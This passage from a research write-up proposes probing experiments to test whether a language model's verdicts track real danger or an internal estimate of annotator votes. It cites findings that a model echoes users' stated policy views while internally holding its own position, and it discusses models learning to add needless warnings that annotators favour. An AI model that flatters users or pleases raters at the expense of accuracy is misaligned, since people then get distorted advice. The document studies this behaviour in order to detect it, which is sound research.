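None of these studies looked for an internal estimate of the annotators' vote and then tested whether the model's verdicts depend on it. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) comes closest. It examines how models respond when someone who already leans towards one side asks for help. On questions of public policy, the model Ministral followed the user's stated view almost perfectly. Yet a probe could identify the side Ministral chose in a separate forced choice with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

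Ministral therefore still represented its own position while writing in support of someone else's. But the other position was one user's opinion, stated in the prompt, whereas an estimate of how annotators would vote has to come from the model's weights. The model's "own" position could itself be a stored majority view.

A direct test would need the share of annotators who prefer each reply. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) defines a suitable quantity for labels, the probability p that an annotator labels an item positive, and compares it with the predictions in models' outputs. A vote probe would estimate the same quantity from the model's internal activity.

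The hardest part would be finding enough cases in which the level of danger doesn't match the annotators' votes, such as a necessary warning that they dislike or a needless one that they like. Researchers would train the vote probe on cases with the same level of danger and the danger probe on cases with the same share of votes, so that neither probe could succeed by using signals of the other quantity. Both probes would then have to work on other subjects, such as wiring, and do better than a classifier given only the wording.

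Next, the researchers would change one representation and see what happened to the verdict, sometimes holding the other at its original value.

| Change inside the model | Verdict depends on danger directly | Verdict depends on a vote estimate that uses danger | Verdict depends on a vote estimate that ignores danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise danger and let the vote estimate respond | Changes | Changes | No change |
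| Raise danger and hold the vote estimate fixed | Changes | No change | No change |
| Raise the vote estimate and hold danger fixed | No change | Changes | Changes |

A model that used danger both directly and to estimate the vote would show a reduced effect when researchers held the vote estimate fixed.

The supposed vote direction might be the general direction for "good" that Liga and colleagues found, which raises every kind of verdict. To rule this out, researchers could ask the steered model what most people would prefer and whether stopping the medicine is dangerous. If it is a vote direction, only the first answer should change. Failing to find a vote direction would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent the estimate in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

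In a more controlled version, researchers could invent a pool of annotators who share a particular mistake, such as believing that a harmless medicine causes withdrawal. Atkinson and colleagues used a similar method when they invented characters with known preferences. The researchers would train a model on the pool's preference comparisons and examine it before and after training. If the model came to favour a needless warning about withdrawal, they could check whether it now represented the medicine as dangerous or only represented that its annotators would want the warning.
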